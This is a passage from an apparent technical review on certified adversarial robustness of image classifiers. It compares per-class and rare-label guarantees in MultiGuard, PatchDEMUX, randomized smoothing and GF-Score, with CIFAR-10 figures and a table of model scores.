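MultiGuard certifies how many true labels will be predicted, but not which ones. If every photograph had two common labels and one rare one, a classifier could miss the rare label every time and still have a certified recall of 67%, about the same as on VOC 2007. In the street example, an attack could reduce the share for "power pole" to 0.8%, so it would probably be the first label lost. A rare label could easily be in this position, as the rare text labels in fourth or fifth place were.

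The average scores don't show how well the guarantees cover rare labels, because MultiGuard weights all images equally and PatchDEMUX pools all labels, so common labels dominate both. MultiGuard's tests also use too few images to assess rare labels well, since a label present in 1% of photographs would appear in about five of the 500 images.

Both methods could provide the missing information, but only in their weaker forms. The single-label method from 2020 gives each label its own radius, and the basic version of PatchDEMUX lists the certified labels for each image. The group limits and the location-aware method guarantee a higher number of correct labels, but no longer guarantee particular ones.

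Researchers could use PatchDEMUX's lists to calculate the share of images on which each label is certified, then plot it against training frequency. As with flip rates, they would need to separate present labels from absent ones. They would also need to account for object size, because Jacob and colleagues attribute some certification failures to masks that cover small objects. A low certified recall for "power pole" might therefore reflect its thin shape more than its rarity.

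### Certified scores for each class

Single-label studies already report certified results by class, and they find large gaps between classes even when every class has the same number of images. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) found that more noise widens these gaps on CIFAR-10. With $\sigma = 0.12$, the smoothed classifier recognised 67% of cats and 92% of automobiles. With $\sigma = 1$, it recognised 22% of cats and 68% of ships, the best class at that level.

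"Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing" proves that smoothing with enough noise shrinks a class's region of the input space if other classes surround it, because most noisy copies of an input near the region's edge fall outside it. A rare label might occupy a small region of this kind, in which case smoothing would make the classifier miss it more often even without an attack. The paper doesn't test multi-label classifiers, though.

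*Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares certified accuracy across all CIFAR-10 classes with that of the worst class. With $\sigma = 0.5$, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 41.4% overall and 14% for the worst class. At a radius of 1, it was 23.4% overall and 2% for the worst class. The paper's training method, which penalises a measure of how the classifier confuses classes, raised worst-class accuracy at radius 0.5 to 20%, a gain of three images out of 50 per class, with almost no change in overall accuracy.

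Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, give the most detailed class-by-class results. They start from the *GREAT Score* (2023), which estimates a lower limit on the L2 perturbation needed to change a prediction. For one input, the score is

$$g(x) = \sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\left(c_{\text{true}} - c_{\text{next}},\, 0\right),$$

where $c_{\text{true}}$ is the confidence in the correct class and $c_{\text{next}}$ the highest confidence in any other. The maximum is about 1.25, and a wrong prediction scores 0. GF-Score averages these values separately for each class.

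The researchers scored 17 CIFAR-10 models and five ImageNet models, all trained to resist attacks. "Cat" was the weakest class in 13 of the CIFAR-10 models and "dog" in the other four, while "automobile" was the strongest in ten. This closely matches the attack results on balanced data. Here are four of the models, under their benchmark names:

| Model | All classes | Automobile | Cat | Best class minus worst | Gini coefficient |
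|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augustin_WRN_ext | 0.526 | 0.654 | 0.335 | 0.319 | 0.105 |
| Augustin2020 | 0.488 | 0.652 | 0.218 | 0.435 | 0.142 |
| Engstrom2019 | 0.126 | 0.232 | 0.038 | 0.234 | 0.327 |
| Wu2020 | 0.105 | 0.134 | 0.062 | 0.111 | 0.194 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that more robust models tend to be less equal, because the difference between the best and worst classes grows with the overall score. But the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the average, tends to fall as the overall score rises on both datasets. The five CIFAR-10 models with the highest overall scores have the five lowest Gini coefficients. As with drops in F1, the conclusion depends on whether the comparison is absolute or relative.

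Two ImageNet models each had a class with a score of 0.000. The score reflects both ordinary mistakes and small margins, so this could mean the model hardly ever recognises the class.

The scores are also less secure than a smoothing certificate for the same classifier because they depend on a temperature setting, which rescales confidence without changing which class scores highest. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2.7 lowered one CIFAR-10 model's overall score from 0.465 to 0.330 and raised another's from 0.232 to 0.290. With a softmax output and a low enough temperature, every correct prediction would score almost 1.25, however close the input was to a decision boundary. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing classes within a model than for proving that a particular prediction is safe.

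A version for multi-label classifiers would need many test examples of each rare label. By Shah and colleagues' formula, with 1,000 examples for each of ten classes, every class average is within 0.07 of its true value, with 95% confidence. With 20 labels and only 10 examples of a rare one, the margin for that label would be 0.72, more than half the scale. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 525 examples of that label.
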